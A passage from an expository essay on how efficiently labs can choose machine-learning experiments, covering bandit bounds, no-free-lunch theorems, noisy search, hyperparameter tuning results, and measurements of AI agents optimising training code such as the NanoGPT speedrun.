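The last column is the natural logarithm of 1/π. If every idea gets the same number of runs, that number has to be large enough to make false alarms rarer than good ideas, so it rises as good ideas get rarer. A lab that decides run by run avoids this, because only the few ideas that keep looking good get many runs. The saving is therefore size-dependent, but it grows very slowly. When good ideas become ten times rarer, from 2% to 0.2%, the minimum number of runs rises tenfold, while the saving grows only from 3.9 to 6.2.

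No allocation scheme can remove the 1/(πε²) term, but the lab can shrink it by improving the ideas it tests. Doubling the share of good ideas halves the term, and doubling their margin cuts it to a quarter.

Simple methods again come close to the minimum number of runs. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam analysed successive halving, which runs each idea once, discards the worse half, runs the survivors twice each, discards half again, and so on. With 1,024 ideas, each round takes 1,024 runs, and ten rounds leave one idea. The method loses many good ideas because it discards half of them after a single noisy run, but the average quality of the survivors rises. The total number of runs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

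*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) gives adaptive strategies that stay within logarithmic factors of the minimum without needing π or ε in advance. In its analysis, a lab that runs every idea the same number of times does much worse. When good and bad ideas have similar averages, such a lab can have trouble telling whether the pool contains any good ideas.

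A lab needs more experiments to find an idea from the top few percent when it doesn't know how good those ideas are. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018) show in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* that the permitted chance of error, δ, then affects the number of experiments needed to search for an idea as well as to confirm it. Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, give a strategy that needs a number of experiments proportional to log(1/δ) × log(1/η)/(ηε²), where η is the top share the lab is aiming for and ε is how far below that share it will settle for. They also show that no strategy can reduce this by more than the factor log(1/η). AI labs can often avoid the extra experiments, because they can measure the existing recipe thoroughly once and then compare each idea with it.

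Real ideas range from bad to good by degrees. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, assume that quality varies continuously up to some maximum, and that the share of ideas within a distance x of the maximum is proportional to x^β. After n runs, the lab's chosen idea falls short of the maximum by about n^(−1/2) if β is below 2, and by about n^(−1/β) if it is above 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. To halve the shortfall, the lab needs about four times as many runs if β is below 2, and about 16 times as many if β is 4, when nearly perfect ideas are very rare.

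### Does this mean that savings are limited?

Someone who expects a limited saving could argue that every insight requires a good idea, that no strategy can find one in fewer than about 1/(πε²) runs, and that simple strategies already get close to that number, so choosing experiments better cannot save much more.

This argument is convincing for schedules, meaning decisions about how many runs to give each idea. Karpathy's coding agent, for example, found one improvement for every 35 experiments. If each experiment tested a new idea once, no schedule could have done much better with the same ideas. But experiment selection also includes deciding which ideas to test, and the argument applies to that choice only if the lab needs certainty, the noise is fixed, the supply of ideas is fixed, and the ideas are unrelated. Real research breaks all four conditions to some extent.

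The need for certainty matters least. If the lab accepts a 15% chance of error instead of 5%, the minimum for finding the best of 25 ideas falls by about half. When good ideas are rare, accepting more errors helps even less, because δ affects only the small confirmation term. A lab could also skip confirmation and adopt every change that looks more likely to help than to hurt. Its models might well improve on average, but it wouldn't know which changes had worked, and a finding must hold up to count as an insight.

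Labs can also reduce the noise by scoring models on more test questions, and sometimes by using the same random seed with and without the change. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs to a quarter, which saves many runs when effects are small. But the lab still has to run each idea at least once, so even without any noise it needs about 1/π runs per success.

The bounds also apply to the number of runs, not to compute, so a lab may save compute by making each run smaller. The number of runs it needs grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. If each run uses a tenth of the compute, the lab therefore saves compute overall as long as this ratio rises by a factor of less than about 3.2. The smaller runs are useful only if the effect carries over to large models.

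Improving the supply of ideas could save much more. The theorems treat π as fixed, but it depends on who proposes the ideas and who throws out the bad ones before any run. If a researcher can rule out 90% of the duds at a glance, as in the earlier example, the share of good ideas among those tested rises from 2% to 17%, and the search term falls by a factor of about 8.5. Bandit theory allows π to rise with every insight, which would make the saving compound until almost every idea works, but it also allows π to fall as the easy ideas run out.

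The assumption that ideas are unrelated is the least realistic, and the proofs depend on it heavily. In Kaufmann and colleagues' argument, idea 7 becomes the best while the other 24 stay the same. That can't happen if the ideas are settings of the same learning rate and performance rises smoothly to a peak, because idea 7 can't be the best when ideas 6 and 8 are both terrible. Even without noise, a lab would have to try about 95 of 100 unrelated settings to be 95% sure of having found the best, whereas 10 runs are enough when performance has a single peak.

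Sengupta's experiment falls outside the theory for a related reason. The bounds assume that each run tests one idea, but each of his runs gave information about all five changes. Carpentier and Valko say their model is for cases in which a candidate's position among the others gives no information about its value. Changes to a training recipe are seldom like that, because they overlap. How many runs the overlap saves depends on how much the researcher already knows about how the ideas are related.

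## No-free-lunch theorems and the worth of prior knowledge

If a researcher knows nothing about how the ideas in a set are related, no way of choosing the next one to test is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. Better experiment selection can still help, because the theorem applies only when the researcher knows nothing useful, and a little knowledge can save many tests.

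### The theorem

The theorem is about a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A function f gives every candidate a score, so each function is one way the world might be. A search strategy tests a candidate, sees its score, uses all the results so far to choose the next one, and never tests the same candidate twice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two strategies a and b, any number of tests m, any measure of performance c and any value k,

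Σ over f of δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ over f of δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that strategy a gets in m tests in world f, and δ equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation is therefore the number of worlds in which a strategy's performance is k. These numbers are always equal, so if all worlds are equally likely, both strategies have the same chance of any given result.

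Suppose a lab can set a training option to low, medium or high, and each setting either works or fails, so there are eight possible worlds. The lab can run only two tests and wants to find as many working settings as it can. One strategy always tests low and then medium. The other tests low first, then medium if low worked or high if low failed, on the assumption that neighbouring settings behave alike.

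| Settings that work | Found by the fixed strategy | Found by the neighbour strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Medium and high | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low and high | 1 | 1 |
| Low and medium | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Each strategy finds no working settings in two worlds, one in four worlds, and two in two worlds. Using the first result doesn't help the neighbour strategy, because medium works in exactly half of the worlds where low works, and high works in exactly half of the worlds where low fails.

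### When the theorem holds

A lab usually knows enough to rule some worlds out, and a later, sharper version of the theorem covers this case. If the remaining worlds are equally likely, every strategy performs equally well if and only if the set of remaining worlds is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any world in the set always gives a world that is also in the set.

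For example, the three worlds in which exactly one setting works are closed under permutation, so knowing that there is exactly one winner doesn't help the lab decide where to look. But if the lab knows that the result changes at most once between low and high, it can rule out two worlds, the one where only medium works and the one where only low and high do. In the other six, the neighbour strategy finds seven working settings in total and the fixed strategy finds six. These six worlds are not closed under permutation, because swapping the scores of medium and high turns the world where only low and medium work into the one where only low and high do, which the lab has ruled out.

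Closed sets are very rare. When each candidate either works or fails, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 2^(n+1) − 1 closed sets for n candidates, out of 2^(2^n) − 1 possible sets of worlds. That is 15 out of 255 for three candidates, 31 out of 65,535 for four, and about one in 10^305 for ten. Igel and Toussaint also show that when worlds are not equally likely, all strategies perform equally well only if any two worlds that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. A randomly chosen set of probabilities meets this condition with probability zero.

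These counts don't prove much by themselves, because real research problems don't come from sets of worlds drawn at random. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that a set isn't closed if neighbouring candidates can never differ in score by as much as the best and worst candidates do, or if the scores can't have as many separate peaks or dips as a shuffle could create. A learning rate plausibly meets both conditions. For settings that vary continuously, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases. The theorem may well apply, however, to a list of ideas with nothing in common.

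### What Wolpert thinks the theorems imply

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average over worlds as a tool for proving things about other cases, and rejects the reading that all worlds are equally likely. He shows that a strategy's chance of achieving a given performance is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's probability multiplied by how the strategy does there. Good performance therefore comes from a match between the strategy and the probabilities. Every strategy that beats random choice in some worlds does worse than random choice in the others, by the same total amount.

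To justify a search method, we need a reason to think that our world is one of those that suit it, and the fact that the real world isn't uniform doesn't give us one. For example, someone looking for a low score would sensibly move towards lower scores, but over all possible worlds, moving towards higher scores beats that method as often as it loses to it.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to track records. Suppose Professor Smith's search methods have beaten Professor Jones's in most past comparisons. Without some assumption about the world, we can't conclude that Smith's are likely to win the next one. Similarly, a lab that trusts its best researcher's taste is assuming that new ideas resemble the old ones in the relevant ways. That assumption is often reasonable, but it may fail when the field changes.

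### The reply from simplicity

Some researchers think one assumption, that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, is good enough for every field. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that if all worlds were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow. They prefer a prior that gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program can describe. They prove that under this prior, some method of predicting unseen yes-or-no labels does better than guessing.

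They call their own result extremely weak, since the method may be only slightly better than guessing. They also give an example in which a preference for simplicity fails completely. There are 16 items, labelled from 0000 to 1111, and the right answer for each is its first digit. If the learner sees the answers for the first eight, they are all 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for every one of the other eight. A random sample of the 16 would very probably have revealed the true rule. So even with a good prior, it matters which experiments a lab runs. (Lattimore and Hutter's results are about prediction from given data, and they note that search is more complicated.)

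Wolpert answers that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which worlds are likely, so it is consistent with the theorems. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't refute the practical point.

The world does seem to contain many simple patterns, and a learner that expects them will often do well. But every method needs assumptions. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows this without averaging over worlds. For every method of predicting the next digit in an endless string of 0s and 1s, there is another method that succeeds on some string where the first fails.

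The theorem still implies that every saving in the search for new candidates comes from knowledge about the problem. (Dropping bad ideas early saves repeated runs of the same idea, which the theorem doesn't count.) An AI system therefore couldn't choose experiments well through intelligence alone. It would need to know how training recipes behave, and the theorem doesn't limit how much it could save with that knowledge.

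### What order is worth

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 unrelated ideas works, and a single test of an idea shows whether it works. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests needed to find one of n winners among N candidates as (N + 1)/(n + 1), whatever the strategy. In this case the average is 512.5 tests.

Suppose that a lab has made 1,024 changes to its training code since the code last worked properly, and that one of them broke it. The lab tests the version halfway through, which shows whether the fault came earlier or later and so rules out 512 changes. By repeating this on the remaining changes, the lab finds the faulty one in ten tests. Testing the changes one at a time would take about 512 tests on average, so the saving is about 51-fold. The saving grows with the number of changes. With 1,048,576 changes, the lab needs 20 tests instead of about 524,000, a saving of more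 than 26,000-fold.

The difference comes from how much each test reveals. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits. The halving tests supply one bit each, while the first test of an unrelated idea supplies about 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. So finding the fault takes at least ten yes-or-no tests, unless the lab has some idea in advance of where it is.

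### What noise does to the saving

If a test can give the wrong answer, one mistake sends the halving search into the wrong half for good. A better method keeps a probability for every position. It tests the point that splits the total probability in half, then raises the probabilities on the side the answer favours and lowers the others. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, it multiplies the probabilities on the favoured side by 1.8 and the others by 0.2. It then repeats the process with the new probabilities, so later answers can undo a mistake.

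Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyse methods of this kind. For n positions and an error rate e, the number of tests is roughly

log₂ n / (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The denominator is the information in one noisy answer. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) likewise reports that this number of tests is necessary and sufficient, on average, when n is large. With only 1,024 positions, the extra tests needed for certainty also matter. The table's last column uses an older bound, which Gretta and Price quote, for a method that is right 95% of the time.

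| Share of answers that are wrong | Rough number of tests | Tests that suffice on average for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 19 | 33 |
| 25% | 53 | 84 |
| 40% | 344 | 513 |

At a 40% error rate, the ordered search needs about as many tests as a blind search through unrelated ideas without noise. But noise also increases the number of tests the blind search needs, so the ordered search still needs far fewer at the same error rate.

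In practice, the error rate often rises near the answer. A run can easily show that a learning rate is ten times too high, but not that it is 1% too high. Gretta and Price therefore look for a position close enough to the answer. In their simulations with a billion positions, simply repeating each halving test took 2.3 times as many tests as their method. Two earlier methods have better theoretical guarantees than simple repetition but did worse in the simulations, and the better of the two would overtake repetition only for impossibly long lists.

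### When choosing tests one by one gains little

Putting the settings in order helps the lab only if a failed test shows which direction to search. Suppose that 1,024 settings are in order, but only ten adjacent ones work. A failure then doesn't show whether the working settings are higher or lower. The lab can find one that works by testing every tenth setting, which takes up to 102 tests, and then find the edges of the working band in at most four more.

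The same contrast appears in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people label. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, describe earlier work showing that, without noise, choosing examples helps greatly in locating a single threshold but in the worst case hardly helps in locating an interval. They also find that heavy noise largely removes the difference between such problems, if the families of possible rules are equally flexible. In the noise model they study most closely, choosing examples nearly always beats taking them at random, though not always by much.

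In another setting, choosing each test based on earlier results can help only a little. Suppose that k of n variables matter, and that each measurement gives a noisy weighted sum of all n. A scientist could fix the weights in advance, or use early results to concentrate on the variables that seem to matter. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, prove that the second approach reduces the worst-case squared error by at most a factor of about log(n/k), where one might have hoped for n/k. If 10 of 1,000 variables matter, that is a factor of about 5 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

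This is because, in the hardest cases, the scientist has used up all the measurements by the time it is clear which factors matter. When the effects are large, the scientist finds them early, and adapting helps much more. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) similarly describes the gains as significant in some cases but not all. The proof also assumes that a measurement covering more factors gives a weaker signal about each. A training run that includes several changes doesn't weaken the signal about each one, so the result is only a rough guide to AI experiments.

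### When many recipes depend on a few unknowns

A lab can also know that its candidate recipes share the same changes. Including or leaving out each of 20 changes gives 1,048,576 recipes, but if the effects of the changes add together, 20 numbers determine the value of every recipe, and any run gives information about all the recipes.

This is a linear bandit, in which each arm has d known features and its average result is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Theorists usually measure performance by regret, the total amount by which T runs fall short of T runs of the best arm. For K unrelated arms, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT). *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) cites a lower bound for linear bandits of order d√T, which doesn't depend on the number of arms, and shows that a simple strategy comes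 close to it.

To bring the average shortfall per run below a given level, a lab therefore needs a number of runs proportional to K if the recipes are unrelated and to d² if they are linear. For the 20 changes, K is 1,048,576 and d² is 400, so knowing that effects add up saves a factor of about 2,600, ignoring constants. Sengupta found that real changes overlap. If every pair of changes can interact, there are 210 unknown numbers instead of 20, and the saving falls to a factor of about 24. If every combination can have its own effect, the saving disappears.

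A lab that only wants to name the best recipe faces a similar limit. Jedra and Proutiere (2020), in *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, use a bound with the same form as Garivier and Kaufmann's:

expected runs ≥ σ² T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

1/T* = max over w of [min over a of (θ·(a* − a))² / (2 (a* − a)ᵀ A(w)⁻¹ (a* − a))]

Here a is the list of features of a losing recipe, a* is the same list for the best recipe, θ is the vector of unknown weights, and A(w) is the sum of wₐ a aᵀ over all recipes. The numerator is the squared gap between the two recipes. The denominator measures how uncertain the lab would be about that gap if it divided its runs according to w. Running other recipes also reduces this uncertainty, so the lab can rule out a recipe it has never run.

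Jedra and Proutiere also consider infinitely many arms, spread over a sphere in d dimensions. To get within ε of the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, a lab needs on the order of (d/ε) × log(1/δ) runs. If the arms were unrelated and nothing else were assumed, no number of runs would be enough.

### What a better prior is worth

Besides knowing how recipes are related, a lab may have beliefs about which are likely to be good. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure the value of both kinds of knowledge. In Thompson sampling, the lab runs each recipe with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Before any runs, the lab's uncertainty about which recipe is best is the entropy

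H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

where pₐ is the probability that recipe a is the best. For 1,024 equally likely recipes, H is ln 1,024, or 6.93. If the lab is already certain, H is zero.

To bound the regret, Russo and Van Roy divide the square of the expected shortfall in a run by the information that the run gives about which recipe is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets this ratio, Γ, as roughly the cost of each bit of information. The lab can't gain more than H in total, and it follows that

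regret ≤ √(Γ H T)

Γ is at most K/2 for unrelated recipes, d/2 for linear ones, and 1/2 if each run reveals how every other recipe would have done. For results between 0 and 1, the regret in a linear problem is therefore at most √(H d T/2).

Suppose ten changes with additive effects make 1,024 possible recipes, and the lab does 1,000 runs. If all the recipes are equally likely to be the best, the bound is 186. If the lab can narrow the choice to 32 equally likely recipes before it starts, the entropy halves to 3.47 and the bound falls to 132. Ruling out 97% of the recipes lowers the bound by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4.

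The gain is larger when measured in compute. The bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 per run after about 3,500 runs with the first prior and half as many with the second. Knowing that the effects add up saves far more, because the same guarantee takes about 355,000 runs without that knowledge. To save as much through beliefs alone, the lab would have to be about 99.5% sure at the start which recipe was best.

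This comparison may understate the value of good priors, because the formula gives only an upper limit on regret. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower limit that depends on the prior, so halving the entropy could save more or less than the bound suggests. Entropy can also overstate how hard a problem is. If a lab splits each setting into ten nearly identical ones, the entropy rises, but finding a good setting is no harder. Dong and Van Roy's analysis avoids this by counting only the information the lab needs to choose nearly as well as possible.

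### What a wrong prior costs

Serafino (2013) argues in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory* that every search method relies on a prior, even if its designer never wrote one down. Many methods rely on performance varying smoothly, and they work badly if performance changes abruptly.

Suppose a lab is 99.9% sure that the one winner among 1,024 candidates is in a particular group of 32. If the candidates are unrelated, the lab tests those 32 first and then the rest. If the candidates are in order and the group is at one end, it uses the halving method, but each test splits the lab's probability in half rather than the list. The table gives the approximate average number of tests, assuming the tests have no noise.

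| Candidates | No prior | Prior is right | Prior is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 512.5 | 16.5 | 528.5 |
| Ordered | 10 | 5 | 16 |

With unrelated candidates, the confident prior saves 496 tests if it is right and wastes 16 if it is wrong. The lab gains on average if such priors are right more than about 3% of the time, which is how often a random group of 32 would contain the winner. In the ordered case, a correct prior saves fewer tests and a wrong one requires 60% more tests than having no prior, so the prior has to be right more than about 55% of the time for the lab to gain on average.

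Overconfidence wastes more compute when results are noisy, because the lab needs more runs to change its mind. Suppose an idea works by a margin equal to the noise, so that an average run provides evidence of 0.5 in the units of the earlier bandit bounds. A lab that gave the idea a 1 in 25 chance needs about six runs to reach even odds, and a lab that gave it 1 in 1,000 needs about 14. If the margin is a third of the noise, they need about 57 and 124 runs.

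These losses are small because the lab keeps testing. If it rules out the true winner, or stops after the first 32 candidates, it never finds the winner. A false belief about structure can do just as much harm. A lab that wrongly assumes a single threshold will finish its ten halving tests and settle on an answer, but its results won't show that a much better setting lies in the half it discarded first.

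## Measured speedups from automated search in machine learning

In theory, a person or program choosing experiments saves many runs if they know how the candidates are related, and hardly any if they don't. Researchers measure the saving in practice with hyperparameter tuning, in which a program picks the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. They count how many runs it takes to find good settings. Since 2025, AI agents have also been rewriting the training code itself. In both cases, the saving could be a fixed factor, or it could grow with the number of possible settings or with the chooser's experience.

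### How tuning methods save runs

The most obvious way to choose settings is to try every combination on a grid. Random search draws each setting at random, and does better when only a few settings matter. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the two methods using nine runs and two settings, only one of which matters. A 3 × 3 grid tries three values of that setting, while random search tries nine. If 5% of the values are good, the grid has about a 15% chance of hitting one and random search has about a 37% chance. This advantage grows with the number of settings. With four settings, a grid with three values of each takes 81 runs and still has about a 15% chance, while 81 random runs have about a 98% chance.

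Another method is to stop weak runs early. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) applies successive halving to training time. Suppose a full run takes 81 units of compute. The program gives 81 candidates one unit each, then the best 27 three units each, then the best nine candidates nine units each, and so on until one candidate gets a full run. This takes 405 units, compared with 6,561 for running every candidate in full, a 16-fold saving. With 729 candidates and full runs of 729 units, the saving would be about 104-fold. But the method depends on early scores predicting final ones, and a lab can't be sure in advance how early it can stop runs without losing good candidates. Hyperband therefore divides its budget among several schedules, some of which stop runs sooner than others.

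*BOHB* (2018) reports that Hyperband's advantage over random search typically shrinks when the budget is large, because Hyperband still draws its candidates at random.

Bayesian optimisation chooses which candidates to run by using the results so far to model how the score depends on the settings. It then runs the candidate that looks most worth trying, given how uncertain the model is. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on a range of problems. They also cite earlier work in which standard Bayesian methods did about as well as random search when there were many settings. Some newer methods cope with many settings by assuming that only a few matter or that their effects add up. As the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect, these methods do badly if someone gives them the wrong number of important settings.

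### From 1.2-fold to 121-fold on the same problems

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2020 competition in which 65 teams submitted tuning programs. The organisers gave each program 128 runs, in 16 rounds of eight, on each of 60 problems that the teams had never seen. They then worked out how many runs random search would have needed to reach the same average score. A score of 0 is as good as a single random guess, and 100 is the best known result.

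| Program | Score after 128 runs | Random runs needed to match it | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (winner) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| NVIDIA (second) | 92.9 | 12,089 | 94 |
| TuRBO, off the shelf | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| hyperopt, off the shelf | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| OpenTuner, off the shelf | 76.9 | 156 | 1.2 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

A simple control for claims about tuning methods is random search with twice the budget. With 256 runs, random search would have beaten two of the nine off-the-shelf tools in the competition and finished only slightly behind a third tool.

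The factor of 121 is so large partly because random search improves very slowly. On average, the winner fell 6.5 points short of the best known results and random search fell 24.2 points short, less than four times as far. On these figures, random search needs about 12 times as many runs to halve its shortfall. The saving therefore depends on how good a result the lab wants, and a lab that would accept decent settings would probably save much less.

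The NVIDIA team took half of its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another tool, Scikit-Optimize. TuRBO alone gave a 22-fold saving, Scikit-Optimize alone gave 17-fold, and the two together gave 94-fold. The combination probably did so much better because each tool sometimes gets stuck, and a few bad failures lower the average a lot. The models were tiny by current standards because each search had to finish within 30 minutes.

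### Learning from earlier tasks

In the final round, the organisers hid the names of the settings, so a program couldn't use what it had learned on earlier problems about a setting such as the learning rate. They later reran every program with the names visible. Four teams' programs improved greatly, for instance by starting from the values that had worked best on earlier problems whose settings had the same names. Programs that ignored the names did no better than before.

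So a prior from earlier tasks can save runs beyond those a good search method already saves. This comparison doesn't show whether the advantage grows with the number of tasks, because it only tests having a prior against not having one.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a longer record of learning, though mostly by people. In this public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where the idea came from. The speedup by then was 31-fold, roughly the product of a factor of 6.7 from techniques imported from papers and libraries, 3.0 from adapted techniques, and only 1.6 from new inventions.

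Imported ideas were also cheap. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of human labour until around the 19th record and about $2,500 afterwards, when contributors had to invent more. The $200 excludes the work of first developing the imported techniques. Prior knowledge therefore saved a great deal of effort, but only until contributors had used up the existing ideas.

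After that, the hours of labour needed for a 1% speedup stayed roughly level while the training time halved. Two prolific contributors told METR that experience hadn't shortened their searches, because good ideas had become harder to find even as their tools and intuitions improved. If that is right, their skill grew about as fast as the difficulty. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two interviews and an AI model's guesses about how long each change took, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The number of experiments may also have changed differently from the hours of labour.

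### Agents that run their own experiments

METR also let six AI models work on the speedrun code, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when retested. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found speedups of about 1.5% and 1%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings.

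People used far less compute per record than the agents did. The two contributors had spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs for 25 records between them, or roughly $300 per record. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so an agent that spent the full $10,000 used $7,000 to $9,000 of compute for the equivalent of one or two records, some 10 to 40 times as much per record. Part of the gap was waste, because METR gave the agents 32 GPUs around the clock, and some of the human records were probably easier. Still, the gap suggests that thinking before running an experiment can save a lot of compute.

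In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. They were good at tuning and at combining published methods, but when the company, which builds tools for AI research, allowed only new ideas, the agents found no improvement. One agent also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, so it may have rejected changes that would have helped by the end of training. However, *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that early stopping made an agent up to 2.4 times more sample-efficient.

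None of these results separate the effect of better choices from that of more trials. Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, comes closer to doing so. The company ran 18 models on identical eight-GPU machines without internet access, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The best run by Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day. The best run by the older Opus 4.8 was still at 3,018 after three days, and the best by GPT-5.6 Sol was at 3,042 after six. Fable 5 therefore got further with a third of Opus 4.8's machine time and a sixth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are each model's best runs, and results varied a lot between attempts. But the ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, so Fable 5 wasn't ahead just because it ran more of them.

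Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The better models were more careful. They repeated borderline tests with three random seeds, retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. In 42 of about 100 runs, the model worked out that comparing two recipes on the same seed removes most of the noise. Part of the saving therefore came from getting more information out of each experiment rather than from picking better ideas.

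The software around a model matters too. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the model Kimi K3 built a small tool for testing changes and used it to run about 90 screening experiments and set 19 confirmed records. This is about one record per five screening experiments, compared with one improvement per 35 experiments for Karpathy's agent. But the speedrun recipe was well behind the best known one, so improvements were probably easier to find.

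Fable 5 got better results than its predecessors, but it didn't find improvements faster as it gained experience during the contest. It removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next week or so. Further improvements became harder to find, and any skill it gained from its experiments didn't make up for that. The larger gain in skill came from replacing one model with the next.

### From 3 times to 52 times in a year

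The largest speedups come from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup.

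The increase from 3 times to 52 times is huge, but it doesn't mean that the newer model chooses experiments 17 times better. Speedups multiply, so 3 times is about 1.6 doublings, 4 times is two, and 52 times is 5.7. The newer model may have had better ideas, tried more of them, or made fewer coding mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report how many trials it took. Faster code also reduces the compute per run, not the number of experiments needed per insight.

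METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. In METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people sped up a fine-tuning script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This saving is in human time, and it could come from quicker coding as easily as from better choices of experiments.

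### Why a large factor may not carry over

AI progress at Anthropic as a whole has sped up by much less than 52 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

One reason for the gap is that speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup. Speedups are much smaller on code that dozens of people have already optimised, such as the speedrun, where agents gained 1% to 1.5%.

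These tests also give much quicker feedback than work on a model like SmolLM3. A speedrun recipe trains in minutes, so an agent can recover from a bad choice almost at once. Hugging Face's standard small test for SmolLM3 took a day and a half on eight chips. In the nearly nine days that Fable 5 spent on the speedrun, the same machine could have run about six such tests. An agent that relies on many small adjustments would make almost no progress with six tests, so the ability to pick the right six would be very valuable.

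Small-scale findings may not hold for large models either. Some do, and large models such as Kimi K2 now use Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the speedrun. But the speedrun's maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were mostly "fiddling with knobs", and thought they were less useful for other models. In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The agents' methods closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

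Open research often has no score to optimise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. A search program can save a hundredfold in compute only after someone has decided what to measure, and that decision may be the hard part of a new research direction.

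## How often machine-learning ideas work, and gains that vanish under fair tuning

Even with an agreed measure, a better score doesn't prove that a new idea works. Researchers have repeatedly retested published improvements to AI training on equal terms, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared. False successes also affect selection, because people and AI systems learn to pick ideas from past results that include them.

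### How a useless idea can win

Researchers usually work harder on their own method than on the baseline, the standard method they compare it with. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline. A team tries 20 combinations of settings for the new method and two for the baseline, and reports the best score of each. If each of the 22 runs is equally likely to score highest, the new method wins 91% of the time. If the team publishes only when its method wins, readers never see the other 9% of comparisons.

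Part of such a win is luck, which the team could detect by repeating the runs with other random seeds. But part of it would remain however many times the team repeated the runs, because the new recipe does train better than the old one. That gain comes from tuning the settings, and the old method would have gained as much from the same tuning.

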